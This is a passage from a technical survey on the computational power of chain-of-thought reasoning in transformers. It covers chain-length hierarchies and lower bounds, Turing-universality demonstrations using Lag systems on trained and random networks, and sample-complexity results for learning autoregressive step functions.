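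The gain begins with linear chains, and a chain as long as the input is not unusually long by current standards. But linear chains might not be enough for some ordinary tasks, such as parsing languages with nested structure, including programming languages. Merrill and Sabharwal show that linear chains can't handle all such languages unless there is a parser that takes roughly n² time. The fastest known general method takes as long as multiplying matrices, which is about n^2.25 with the new exponent. A limit on multiplying matrices does not by itself rule out a faster parser, so whether linear chains are enough remains open.

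The result for polynomial chains was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. However, polynomial chains can be impractically long. An n⁵ chain for a thousand-token prompt would have 10¹⁵ tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running polynomially many passes of a large model is likely to be intractable.

### Longer chains are strictly stronger

It is natural to ask whether the rows of that table really differ, or whether some clever transformer could do in n tokens whatever others do in n². In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the rows do differ, without relying on any conjecture. For any reasonable chain length r that is at least as long as the input, and for any ε greater than zero,

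CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. With n^1.01 tokens, for example, transformers can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with a number of tokens proportional to n.

The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Combined with Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations, this gives a chain of inclusions:

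CoT(n) ⊆ TIME(n³) ⊊ TIME(n⁹) ⊆ CoT(n⁹)

Chains of length n⁹ are stronger than chains of length n, but this result is too coarse to separate n from n².

Le and colleagues refine it by padding the input. For an input of length n, suppose that chains of n² tokens could solve no more problems than chains of n tokens. Take a problem that transformers can solve with n³ tokens, which is a million tokens for an input of 100. Now add about 1,000 meaningless stars to the input. The problem is no harder, but a million is now only about the square of the input's length. By the supposition, some transformer can solve the padded problem with a number of tokens proportional to the padded length. A transformer given the original 100 tokens can write the stars at the start of its chain and then solve the padded problem. In general it needs about n^1.5 tokens, which is less than n². So n³ tokens would be no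 better than n², and therefore no better than n. Repeating the argument gives the same conclusion for n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the coarse result.

Much of the paper deals with making attention ignore the stars at the right moments. The paper leaves open whether an extra logarithmic factor would add power, and what happens when the chain is shorter than the input. The theorem guarantees that some problems need the longer chain, but it doesn't identify any that people care about.

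### How long a chain particular problems need

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds on chain length for several familiar problems, for transformers in which each attention head takes all its information from the one position with the highest score. The chain must grow at least in proportion to N to determine whether N bits contain an odd or even number of 1s (parity), to compute the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, or to find the median of N numbers. Deciding whether a path exists in a network takes a chain at least proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. These bounds don't depend on any conjecture, and the shortest chains Amiri and colleagues could construct match them up to logarithmic factors.

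For any transformer of this kind, the proof fixes a fraction of the input symbols so that they capture most of the attention, whatever the other symbols are. Each vector inside the model then depends on only a handful of the symbols that are still free. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the proof can also fix every symbol that any of the chain's tokens depends on and still leave many symbols free. The model's answer is then the same whatever those free symbols are. Some problems can still be solved under this restriction. For example, a single 0 settles whether all the bits are 1, and one attention head can detect it without any chain. But flipping any free bit changes the parity of the input, so the model must compute parity incorrectly on some inputs.

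For finite automata, this means that either the problem is in AC0 and the model needs no chain, or the chain must be at least proportional to the input length. For multiplication, the standard school method takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues use the Fourier transform to construct a chain of about N log N tokens.

Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so a transformer that can average over many positions might compute them in a single pass. These bounds may therefore be a consequence of restricting each head to one position. The paper's experiments suggest that this restriction is not so unrealistic. Small models trained on parity, with up to 500 bits, stayed accurate if they wrote down every second or third running result, but generally not if they skipped more. A model that multiplied 12-digit numbers without a chain did worst on the middle digits, which depend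 on the most input digits. Two deployed reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also produced chains at least proportional to the length of the problem. But the theorems are about the worst input of each length, and a different attention mechanism might permit much shorter chains that a model could still learn.

### One logic gate per token

Li and colleagues prove the benefit of chain of thought by showing that a transformer can imitate circuits instead of Turing machines. With T intermediate tokens, a transformer with constant precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, provided the size of its vectors grows like log n. Each token records the output of one gate, and the transformer looks up earlier outputs to compute later ones. A long narrow circuit, in which each gate depends on the one before, therefore takes no more tokens to imitate than a shallow circuit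 with the same number of gates.

Together with the AC0 bound, this proves that chain of thought extends what transformers can compute at constant precision. They can solve the five-cup problem with a chain proportional in length to the number of swaps, but not without a chain. In experiments, Li and colleagues found that intermediate steps also greatly improved small models' accuracy on such tasks.

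Their transformer is less like a general procedure than Merrill and Sabharwal's, because its position vectors encode which gates feed which, and the construction allows a different transformer for every input length. Theorists call such a result non-uniform. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that when this method simulates a Turing machine, the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the length of the run. By contrast, the model that adds 1 to a number needs six rules regardless of how many digits the number has.

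Non-uniform models can also do things that no algorithm can. One example is deciding, from an input of n identical marks, whether the nth program in a numbered list of all computer programs ever stops. The answer for each n is a single bit, so a family with a separate transformer for each input length can have the right bit built into each one. The theorem is therefore good evidence that T tokens provide T steps of serial work, even with very coarse arithmetic, but weak evidence that a single compact set of weights could use those steps on problems of every size.

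### Attention and precision in real models

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction makes two small changes to the standard transformer. A token cannot attend to itself, and each part of a layer can normalize a chosen portion of its input instead of the whole vector. The model also always produces one definite token, whereas real language models sample from a probability distribution. Nowak and colleagues regard the usual comparison between language models and Turing machines as something of a category error, since a Turing machine accepts or rejects an input and a language model assigns probabilities to texts. They instead compare language models with Turing machines that make random choices, and find that transformers with chain of thought can produce every probability distribution over texts that those machines can, so universality does not depend on removing the randomness.

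Attention and precision are more serious problems. The construction uses "saturated" attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest zero. Real models use softmax, which always gives lower-scoring positions some weight, and the layer-norm hash produces scores that are extremely close together. When the head is 1,000 squares from the start, the hash for square 1,001 scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below a perfect match, and it takes about 41 bits to tell the two apart. Rounding the scores to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, produces a tie between displacements of 4 and 5. With 32-bit numbers, the first tie between neighbours is at 64 and 65. Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor would make softmax behave like saturated attention, but Brösamle and Eckstein object that the factor would have to grow polynomially with the length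 of the text, which would require unrealistically large weights.

Their own construction avoids the problem by keeping almost every number inside the model at −1, 0 or 1 and writing positions in binary. Displacements 4 and 5 become 100 and 101, which differ by a whole bit. A perfect match scores clearly higher than every near miss, so softmax needs only a modest scaling factor. When rounding shifts a value slightly, a small network directly after the attention step returns it to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. They calculate that bfloat16 is enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

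This requires extra layers. To find the latest token that wrote on a given square, the model does a binary search that settles one bit of the position at a time. It also adds up recent head moves one layer after another, starting from a record of the head's position that it writes into the chain at regular intervals. Each doubling of the maximum length adds one bit to the positions and a constant number of layers to the model.

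The table compares these constructions when each simulates a Turing machine. T is the length of the longest run the model must handle, S is the largest amount of tape, and t is the length of the actual run.

| Construction | Layers | Vector size | Precision | Attention | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log T | saturated | t |
| Li and colleagues | constant | log T | constant | softmax | t log t |
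| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | softmax | t |
| The same, with summaries | log S | log S | log log S | softmax | t |

Every row of the table requires precision, width or depth to grow with the length of the run, so strictly speaking, "Turing-complete" describes a transformer that can be given more of these for longer runs. This is not much of an objection in practice because the growth is logarithmic, and going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the logarithm. A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues keeps the weights of a softmax transformer fixed, but the precision still grows and the number of tokens becomes exponential in t.

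Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which idealization better predicts what trained models do. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku search algorithm, which tries a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks when it gets stuck. Six-layer models performed badly on chains of up to about 16,000 tokens, even though they had trained on chains of that length. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers largely fixed the problem. This is what their theorem, unlike the log-precision results, would lead one to expect. However, the evidence comes from a single task, and extra layers help models in many ways unrelated to binary search.

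### Finite context and summaries

The last idealization is unlimited context. In the constructions without summaries, the model may have to look back at any earlier token, so a run of a billion steps needs a context of about a billion tokens. Real models have a fixed context window, and a model that can only append to its chain eventually fills it.

Summarized chain of thought offers a way round this. The model writes for a while, summarizes the current state of its work, and then continues with only that summary in its context. For a Turing machine, the summary consists of the state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Brösamle and Eckstein, who took the idea from earlier work, prove that the context then needs to be only about as long as the tape the machine uses, however long the machine runs. If the model summarized too often, most of its output would be copies of the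 tape, and if it summarized too rarely, the context would overflow. They therefore have the model write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the last summary before it starts the next one, which keeps the total length of the chain proportional to the number of steps the machine takes.

The saving can be enormous, because a machine may run for exponentially more steps than its tape has cells. The search algorithm for Sudoku, for example, may have to try a huge number of digits, but its state at any moment is just a partly filled grid and a list of choices to revisit. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer model with summaries on puzzles that the algorithm solves in at most 4,096 tokens. The model solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each, hundreds or thousands of times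 more than anything in its training. They attribute this to the constant size of the summaries, so a segment late in a long run looks much like one from a short run. The training examples were the written-out steps of a conventional solver, so the model did not have to discover the method itself.

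## Demonstrations that existing and untrained models can run any program

The universality proofs above depend on choosing a transformer's weights, so they leave open whether any trained model can run arbitrary programs. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that one commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, can do so without changes to its weights. In January 2026, Lewandowski and colleagues showed the same for small, untrained networks with random weights. Both demonstrations use the Lag system, an old and very simple kind of computer.

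### Lag systems

A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it matches the first few symbols of the string to a rule, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. It stops when it writes a halting symbol or when no rule matches. The logician Hao Wang introduced these systems in 1963 and showed that they can carry out any computation.

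The following Lag system has three rules, each of which depends on the first two letters of the string:

- If neither letter is a capital, append a copy of the first.
- If the second is a capital, append the first as a capital.
- If the first is a capital, append it in lower case.

| Step | String | First two letters | Letter appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w o R d | w o | w |
| 2 | o R d w | o R | O |
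| 3 | R d w O | R d | r |
| 4 | d w O r | d w | d |
| End | w O r d | | |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, but the capital has moved one place to the left. Schuurmans and colleagues simulate a Turing machine in much the same way. The string holds the tape, and a mark on one symbol shows the head's position and the machine's state. On a tape of n squares, moving the head left takes 2n steps of the Lag system.

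Moving the head right takes far more steps than moving it left. A rule can change only the symbol that is being moved to the back of the string, and the change can depend only on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour. A mark can therefore pass to the left but never directly to the right. Instead, one mark circles the string leftwards repeatedly, and a second mark moves one place left for each full circuit. When the second mark reaches the square to the right of the head, the head moves there. This takes about n³ steps. With 100 squares, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400. By the same formulas, the eight-step calculation that added 1 to eleven would take more than 400 steps.

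### Decoding with a sliding window

Schuurmans and colleagues start the model's context window at the beginning of the string, whereas the usual practice when a text outgrows the window is to keep the latest tokens and drop the oldest. The model generates output from the window's contents, the surrounding software appends that output to the end of the whole string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The window never returns to a symbol it has passed, which has the same effect as deleting it. The loop is therefore a Lag system whose rules are the model's outputs for every possible content of the window.

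The paper acknowledges that this is an odd way to run a language model. Google trained the model to predict the token right after the window, but this procedure may place the output thousands of symbols later. The two procedures are the same if the whole string fits in the window, but in the demonstration the window holds only two symbols besides a fixed system prompt (text that precedes every query).

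Schuurmans and colleagues also have to let the model output two symbols in some cases. A model that adds exactly one symbol for each symbol it passes can never lengthen the string, so its memory stays the size of its input, and they prove that such a system is not universal. Each output ends with a stop token, which the software discards.

### 2,027 rules, checked one at a time

A machine is universal if it can imitate a single universal Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues compiled the one with 15 states and 2 symbols mentioned earlier into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules output two symbols. The system prompt contained all the rules, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token, and fixed all random seeds. They then tested each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols,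 and the model produced the right output every time.

This finite check covers runs of any length, because each query contains only the system prompt and two symbols, so the model's output can't depend on the length of the run or the rest of the string. Suppose the string is correct after k steps. Its first two symbols match one of the rules, and the model executes that rule correctly, so the string is correct after k + 1 steps. By induction, it stays correct for as long as the run continues.

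The argument holds only if the model's error rate is exactly zero. If the model got one rule application in a million wrong at random, more than 60 percent of rightward moves on a tape of 100 squares would contain at least one error. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more practical approach and tests multi-step execution directly, with a benchmark built from tag systems, from which Wang derived Lag systems.

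A proof about a particular commercial model can also be verified only while the model is available. Lewandowski and colleagues report that a later version, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, had passed the same kind of test before Google deprecated it, after which outsiders could no longer verify the result. They repeated the work on an open-weight model from Meta, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with a smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. This model also executed every rule correctly. Although it only had to look up entries in a table in its prompt, finding a prompt that worked took an automated process of trial and error, which used the rules the model had got wrong as feedback.

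The model does only one table lookup at a time. The string outside the model supplies all the memory, and the software keeps track of the position by always presenting the next pair. This is acceptable for a claim about universality, since a Turing machine's tape is also separate from its rules, and the software makes no decisions about the computation. (Schuurmans's 2023 demonstration needed an external memory and a program to parse the model's output, and the 2024 method was designed to avoid both.) But the setup is quite unlike ordinary chain of thought, where the model has to find the relevant part of a long text itself. Small models had trouble finding the next swap in the five-object experiments described earlier, and the sliding window removes that difficulty.

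### Frozen random networks

The 2024 paper ends with the "admittedly extreme" conjecture that almost every randomly initialized language model is already a universal computer, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with frozen random weights.

A system prompt doesn't help such a network, because it hasn't learned to interpret text. The researchers instead trained two additional networks around it, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each symbol of the Lag system into a vector, the frozen network turns a pair of these vectors into an output vector, and the decoder turns that output back into a symbol. The symbols' vectors form a codebook. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the combined system reproduces all 1,857 rules correctly, and then the same induction applies.

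The experiments tested three architectures: an attention network, a recurrent network, and a network that updates a small linear model by gradient descent as it reads. Each had 30 random initializations. At a width of 64 numbers per vector, every run found a working codebook within 20,000 training iterations, and some took only about 1,000. The search could fail below a certain size, which differed between architectures.

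### How much of the work the codebook does

Training a codebook is still training, and it may have stored much of the rule table in the codebook. The table has 1,857 entries, nearly all of them a single choice among about 250 symbols, for a total of less than 15,000 bits. A codebook of 250 vectors with 64 numbers each has 16,000 adjustable numbers, so it could in principle store the whole table at less than one bit per number. Training also used every rule at every iteration, so no rules were left to test whether the codebook had learned a pattern or fitted each case separately.

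The codebook assigns a vector to each symbol separately, but the rules depend on pairs of symbols, so the frozen network still has to combine the two vectors in a usable way.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings of two-layer transformers and left all the layers in between random. The embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input and those that select a token at the output. At a width of 1,024, these models reached 100 percent accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, looking up a value by its marker, adding 10-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The modular addition test used pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, so the embeddings can't simply have stored the answers. The random layers already contained operations that could perform these tasks when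 combined with suitable embeddings.

The random transformer's accuracy depended heavily on its width. At width 16, it got 1.3 percent of modular additions right, while a fully trained transformer of the same width got 97.2 percent. Random layers also stored arbitrary facts poorly. Zhong and Andreas tested this with a random table, which had no pattern to exploit. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorized 80.5 percent of the entries, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter, while one with random layers memorized 4.5 percent, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter.

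The Lag system's table lies somewhere between these cases. It is long but has plenty of regularity, because a short procedure generates it from a Turing machine's table of 30 entries. It is unknown how much of that regularity the codebooks used.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) consider continuous functions instead of programs. They prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given the right "soft prompt" (a list of vectors that need not correspond to any words). Each vector encodes a sample point and the function's value there. Attention then averages the values, giving most of the weight to the samples closest to the query. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt. The prompt contains all the information about the function, and the random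 layer does the comparing and averaging.

### Does training add only programmability?

If computational power means universality, the evidence supports the claim by Lewandowski and colleagues that training adds only programmability. The frozen networks can run every program Llama can, and once the codebook exists, running a new program takes only a new string.

But universality is a coarse measure of power because it ignores size and time. In the experiments at width 16, training increased what the network could do in a single step. None of the embeddings that the researchers' training found made the random version do addition reliably. The Lag system feeds the network only two symbols at a time, so its success is little evidence about tasks in which one step must draw on a long text.

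The models also differ greatly in how much work it takes to program them. Someone can program Llama by writing down the rules and asking it to follow them. Programming a random network takes thousands of rounds of optimization, run by someone who already knows every rule. Training has turned Llama into an interpreter of instructions in ordinary text, at least for rules this simple. An untrained network becomes an interpreter only for the one machine that its codebook encodes, although that machine is universal.

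### A prompt for every computable function

Lag systems compute very slowly, and people don't use language models with a sliding window. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, avoid both problems by returning to weights chosen by hand. They construct one transformer of fixed size that uses ordinary chain of thought. Every computable function has a prompt that makes this transformer compute it for inputs of any length.

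The existence of such a transformer follows from earlier theorems, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Their contribution is a simple construction with known costs. The prompt is a program in a small language with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move a head, write a symbol, halt, or jump to another instruction depending on the symbol under a head. The whole scheme needs only 23 different tokens. This program, for instance, adds one more 1 to a row of 1s, starting from the leftmost:

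1. Move right.
2. If this square holds a 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write a 1.
4. Halt.

The chain of thought records each step of the program: move right, jump, move right, jump, and so on. Each move or write takes one token. A jump takes more, because the model counts out the distance in the program one token at a time. For a row of three 1s, the chain of thought is 12 tokens long.

The transformer can't have memorized all computable functions, since there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many weights. A finite prompt also can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. Encoding the input and extracting the answer each take time proportional to the length of what they process, which is too little time to do the computation itself.

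If a two-tape Turing machine takes t steps, the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to t. For machines with more tapes it needs about t log t, because it has to fit their contents onto two tapes. This is close to what Merrill and Sabharwal achieve with a separate transformer for each task. But the constant of proportionality can be large. The construction uses 27 instructions for each working state of a two-tape machine, so 15 states become a program of 406 instructions, and a single jump may take about 400 tokens.

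The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and saturated attention, and it requires even finer distinctions between attention scores than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does. The proof allows for differences as small as the inverse fifth power of the text's length, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for a thousand tokens. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the prompt, so someone must already have an algorithm to write down. No general method can check whether a given prompt computes the intended function on every input, since that is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

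### Universality is cheap

A corollary in the 2024 paper makes universality less impressive. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same decoding loop. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts the next symbol from only the previous three, and n-gram models like it are far older than neural language models. Each rule of the Lag system has two input symbols and at most two output symbols, so the entire rule fits in one table entry.

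Nobody expects a universal 4-gram table to find a proof or debug a program by itself, so universality can't explain why trained language models are good at these tasks. Universality may still be necessary for fully general reasoning, in the sense that a system confined to shallow computation would fail on some problems.

Boman points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (2026) that a model's failure at a task does not show that its architecture makes success impossible. A model that fails at a planning problem may still be universal, but the prompt it needs to succeed might be a complete planning algorithm that nobody has written.

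A trained model must therefore differ from an untrained one in the programs that training has put into its weights and in how little prompting they need, which the length of the request roughly measures. At about 17 bits per token, a 20-token request carries at most about 340 bits. If that is enough to make a model search a program's history for a bug by repeated halving, the request can't contain much of the method, particularly if it never mentions halving. Most of the method must come from the weights, even if the chain of thought then spells it out in full. The Llama demonstration put all 1,857 rules in the prompt, so it shows that the model can follow a table but doesn't show what other procedures it has learned.

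Lewandowski and colleagues similarly describe reinforcement learning on checkable answers as teaching a reasoning model to search for better prompts for itself, which shifts the work of programming from the user to the model. This learned search is close to a policy in the sense used earlier, but we can't infer from universality whether a model has one policy for every subject or many separate routines.

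## Learning theory: how many examples it takes to learn a repeated step

If most of a model's method comes from its weights, the model must have learned it in training. Learning theory can show whether that is feasible, at least for idealized learners, while expressivity results can't. In the standard set-up, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, an unknown rule labels random inputs from a fixed distribution. The learner sees some of these labelled examples and produces a predictor. It succeeds if, with high probability, the predictor is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. The number of examples the learner needs is called the sample complexity.

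A model applies the same step function to produce every token in a chain of thought, so it has only one rule to learn, and a worked solution of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 examples of that rule. Learning to produce long chains therefore needn't take as many worked solutions as their length suggests, even though one wrong token can spoil the answer.

### A separate linear rule for each step

An early result of this kind did without the shared rule. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors, which are about as simple as predictors get. They multiply each input bit by a weight, add up the results, and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A linear predictor famously can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. With one intermediate token, two linear steps can:

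1. Write z = 1 if x + y is at least 2, and z = 0 otherwise.
2. Write 1 if x + y − 2z is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Malach proves that a linear next-token predictor can compute in T steps anything that a circuit of T threshold gates can, with one token per gate. These circuits can simulate Turing machines with polynomial overhead, so for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of traces from which a linear next-token predictor can learn it efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all these functions from inputs and answers alone. Traces help because they give the learner intermediate results as labels. For example, no linear threshold rule can compute the XOR of x and y from x and y alone. But if the trace also includes z = x AND y, one linear threshold rule can compute z from x and y, and another can compute the XOR from x, y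 and z.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the traces, which can be long. Malach defines length complexity as the smallest number of intermediate tokens that a class of predictors needs to compute a class of functions. More powerful predictors need fewer tokens but are harder to train. Take the parity of an unknown subset of 64 bits, and suppose each step can compute the parity of up to k bits. The chain may need 63 tokens when k = 2 but only nine when k = 8, eight for groups of eight bits and one to combine them. But the learner has to discover which bits each step uses. There are about 2,000 ways to choose up to two bits out of 64, and about 5 billion ways to choose up to eight. For a broad family of algorithms that includes variants of gradient descent, training time grows roughly with the number of choices.

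Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using traces that spelled out the whole multiplication algorithm. It got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right, the same share as a 7-billion-parameter transformer specialized in arithmetic. GPT-4 got 5.3 percent. The detailed traces evidently made up for much of what the network's architecture lacked, although it had trained on three quarters of all possible pairs of numbers.

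In Malach's theorem, each step has its own predictor, as in the XOR example. A chain of 10,000 steps therefore requires learning 10,000 predictors, and the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain.

### The same rule at every step

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the same step function f produces every token in the chain, a property called time invariance. The learner starts with a set F of candidate step functions that includes f. From each prompt, f runs for T steps, producing one token per step, and the last token is the answer. The learner trains on prompts paired with either the final token alone (answer-only supervision) or all T tokens (trace supervision). In both cases, it must then predict the final token for a new prompt.

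If F is finite, about log|F| examples are enough, where |F| is the number of candidates. This bound and the later ones also include a factor of about 1/ε and some smaller terms. Suppose each candidate takes 1,000 bits to write down, so there are 2^1,000 of them, or about e^693. A candidate that is wrong more than 1 percent of the time agrees with a random example with probability less than 0.99, and with 70,000 of them with probability less than e^−703. The chance that at least one such candidate fits all 70,000 examples is therefore below one in ten thousand, so the learner can safely choose any candidate that fits.

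The length of the chain doesn't affect this argument, because running the candidate rules for a million steps instead of ten doesn't create any new candidates. The argument holds even if the examples show only final answers. It is the main theoretical reason to think that a general procedure could be learned from few examples, since the number needed depends on the length of the written rule, not on how many steps it runs.

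Counting candidates doesn't work if the rule has real-valued weights, since there may be infinitely many candidates. Theorists instead use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes if the number is at least a", with one rule for each value of a, have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number either way, but given two different numbers, no rule labels the smaller one yes and the larger one no. A class with VC dimension 100 can fit any labels on some set of 100 inputs, so knowing the labels of 99 of them doesn't help predict the last one. The number of examples needed to learn a single step is proportional to the VC dimension.

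When the tokens are bits, Joshi and colleagues prove that learning chains of T steps takes at most about T·VCdim(F) examples with answers alone, or about VCdim(F)·log T with traces. For a VC dimension of 100 and chains of 10,000 steps, that means 1,000,000 answers or about 1,330 traces, before constants and the accuracy factor. Some classes with these values do need hundreds of thousands of answers, because a learner that has seen fewer than 500,000 will probably still be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

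Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, give a simple example of how this happens. Each rule contains a secret string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the string, the rule writes the string's next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. Suppose the string begins 00001011 and the chain has four steps:

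| Prompt | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 1 |
| 00 | 0010 | 0 |
| 000 | 0101 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1011 | 1 |

Each answer contains one bit of the unknown part, 1011, so a learner that sees only the answers needs all four prompts. The last trace contains all four bits. With chains of 10,000 steps, a learner that sees only the answers would have to collect 10,000 bits, one per answer.

The rule in this example is a long list, so there are too many candidate rules for the counting argument to guarantee learning from few examples. Learning from answers alone can take many examples when the step function stores a lot of information, but not when it has a short description.

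### Finding a rule that fits

Even with enough examples, the learner still has to find a rule that fits them, and traces help most with this search. Every token in a trace is a labelled example of a single step, so for linear predictors, standard linear programming finds a fitting rule in polynomial time. If the learner sees only the answers, it also has to work out the missing tokens. Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn repeated linear predictors from answers alone, provided that shallow threshold circuits are hard to learn. That hardness would follow from the security of RSA encryption, among other assumptions.

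Magen, Joshi and Vardi (October 2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved the same result assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. They did it by finding a better way to pack a circuit into one reused linear rule. Such a rule applies the same weight at every step to the token a given distance back, so two connections in the circuit that span the same distance would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates' outputs so that no two distances are equal. For example, four gates can go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, with zeros written at the steps in between, because the distances between pairs of gates are then 1 through 6, each occurring once. A circuit of s gates takes about s² tokens, whatever its depth, while the number of tokens in the earlier packing by Joshi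 and colleagues grew exponentially with depth.

A single neuron can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation if it runs repeatedly on its own output, and it can still be learned efficiently from traces. Magen and colleagues trained one on 4,000 traces of the activations inside an image classifier, and it agreed with the classifier on about 99.5 percent of test images. However, the neuron needs a weight for every connection in the circuit, so longer computations require more weights. This makes it more like a program with every loop unrolled than a compact rule.

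### Paying for the program and not the run

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a class of step functions that could run any program, where the number of traces needed to learn a program depends on the program's length, not its running time. Their solution works much like Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which simulates one step of a Turing machine per token. All the step functions in the class share the same lookup mechanism and differ only in the Turing machine's rule table.

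Looking up the symbol under the machine's head requires attention, because the machine may have written that symbol thousands of tokens earlier. A linear rule that uses only the last d tokens can't reach that far back. Its memory is limited to d bits, so any computation that uses more memory requires more weights, and therefore more examples.

A machine with S states has 3S entries in its table, one for each combination of a state with 0, 1 or a blank. Each entry has 6S possible values, so there are (6S)^(3S) candidate tables, and about S log S traces are enough. For 15 states, the full bound is about 41,000 traces for 99 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. A universal machine can have as few as 15 states, so by this bound a general interpreter takes no more traces to learn than any other program of that size, provided traces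 of it running are available.

The learning algorithm is almost trivial. Each token in a trace records what the machine did in a given state when it read a given symbol, and the learner copies this into its table. The machine that added 1 to eleven had six rules, and its trace used five of them. The sixth, for a carry that runs past the leftmost digit, appears in the trace for 111, so these two traces are enough to learn how to add 1 to a number of any length.

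Learning the step is this easy because every candidate already contains the lookup machinery. A transformer also has to learn the lookup machinery, which was hard for small models in the five-object experiments.

### Removing the length altogether

In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues removed the factor of log T from the bound for traces, proving that the number of examples need not depend on T. Their bound instead multiplies the VC dimension d by the dual VC dimension d*, which can be exponentially larger than d. In July, Li (2026) removed this factor too in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, showing that learning to get whole traces right takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning the one-step rule. But Li's learner is too slow to be practical, because for each new prompt it has to consider every trace that any candidate rule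 could produce.

In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same bound for binary tokens with a practical method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the traces and choose each token by a vote among them. Twenty-one predictors are enough for 10,000 steps and 99 percent confidence.

| Supervision | Result | Examples needed, up to constants and accuracy factors | With d = 100 and T = 10,000 |
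|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Joshi and colleagues | T·d | 1,000,000 |
| Traces | Joshi and colleagues | d·log T | 1,330 |
| Traces | Hanneke and colleagues | d·d* | 10,000 if d* = d |
| Traces | Li; Altabaa and colleagues | d | 100 |

Getting 10,000 tokens in a row right is as easy as getting one right, because the errors are far from independent. A learner with one wrong entry in its rule table fails on the prompts that use that entry and succeeds on all the others, however long the chains are. The earlier calculation of how errors build up over fifteen steps assumed independence, so it does not apply here.

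Li also proved that a single predictor that fits all the training traces can still need the extra log T in bad cases. Voting helps because the predictors make mistakes at different steps, so most of them are right at each step. Altabaa and colleagues show that a single predictor can get nearly the same accuracy by training on traces that the voting predictors generate for new prompts.

With answers alone, how fast the number of examples needed grows with T depends on the class of step functions. For nearly any growth rate between constant and linear, such as log T or √T, Hanneke and colleagues construct a class that needs examples at that rate. They also prove that no measure like the VC dimension can both identify the classes for which this number grows more slowly than T and bound its growth.

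Real models usually sample their tokens, which weakens the guarantees. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, point out that a trace then shows one random outcome at each step, not the probabilities behind it. Small errors in those probabilities can add up over the chain. To guarantee an error of at most ε in the final probabilities after T steps, their general bound requires learning single steps to within ε/T, and for some classes a much looser tolerance would not be enough. Even so, for a randomized version of the linear predictor that sees the last d tokens, with chains of d² steps, about d traces are enough, compared with about d² final answers.

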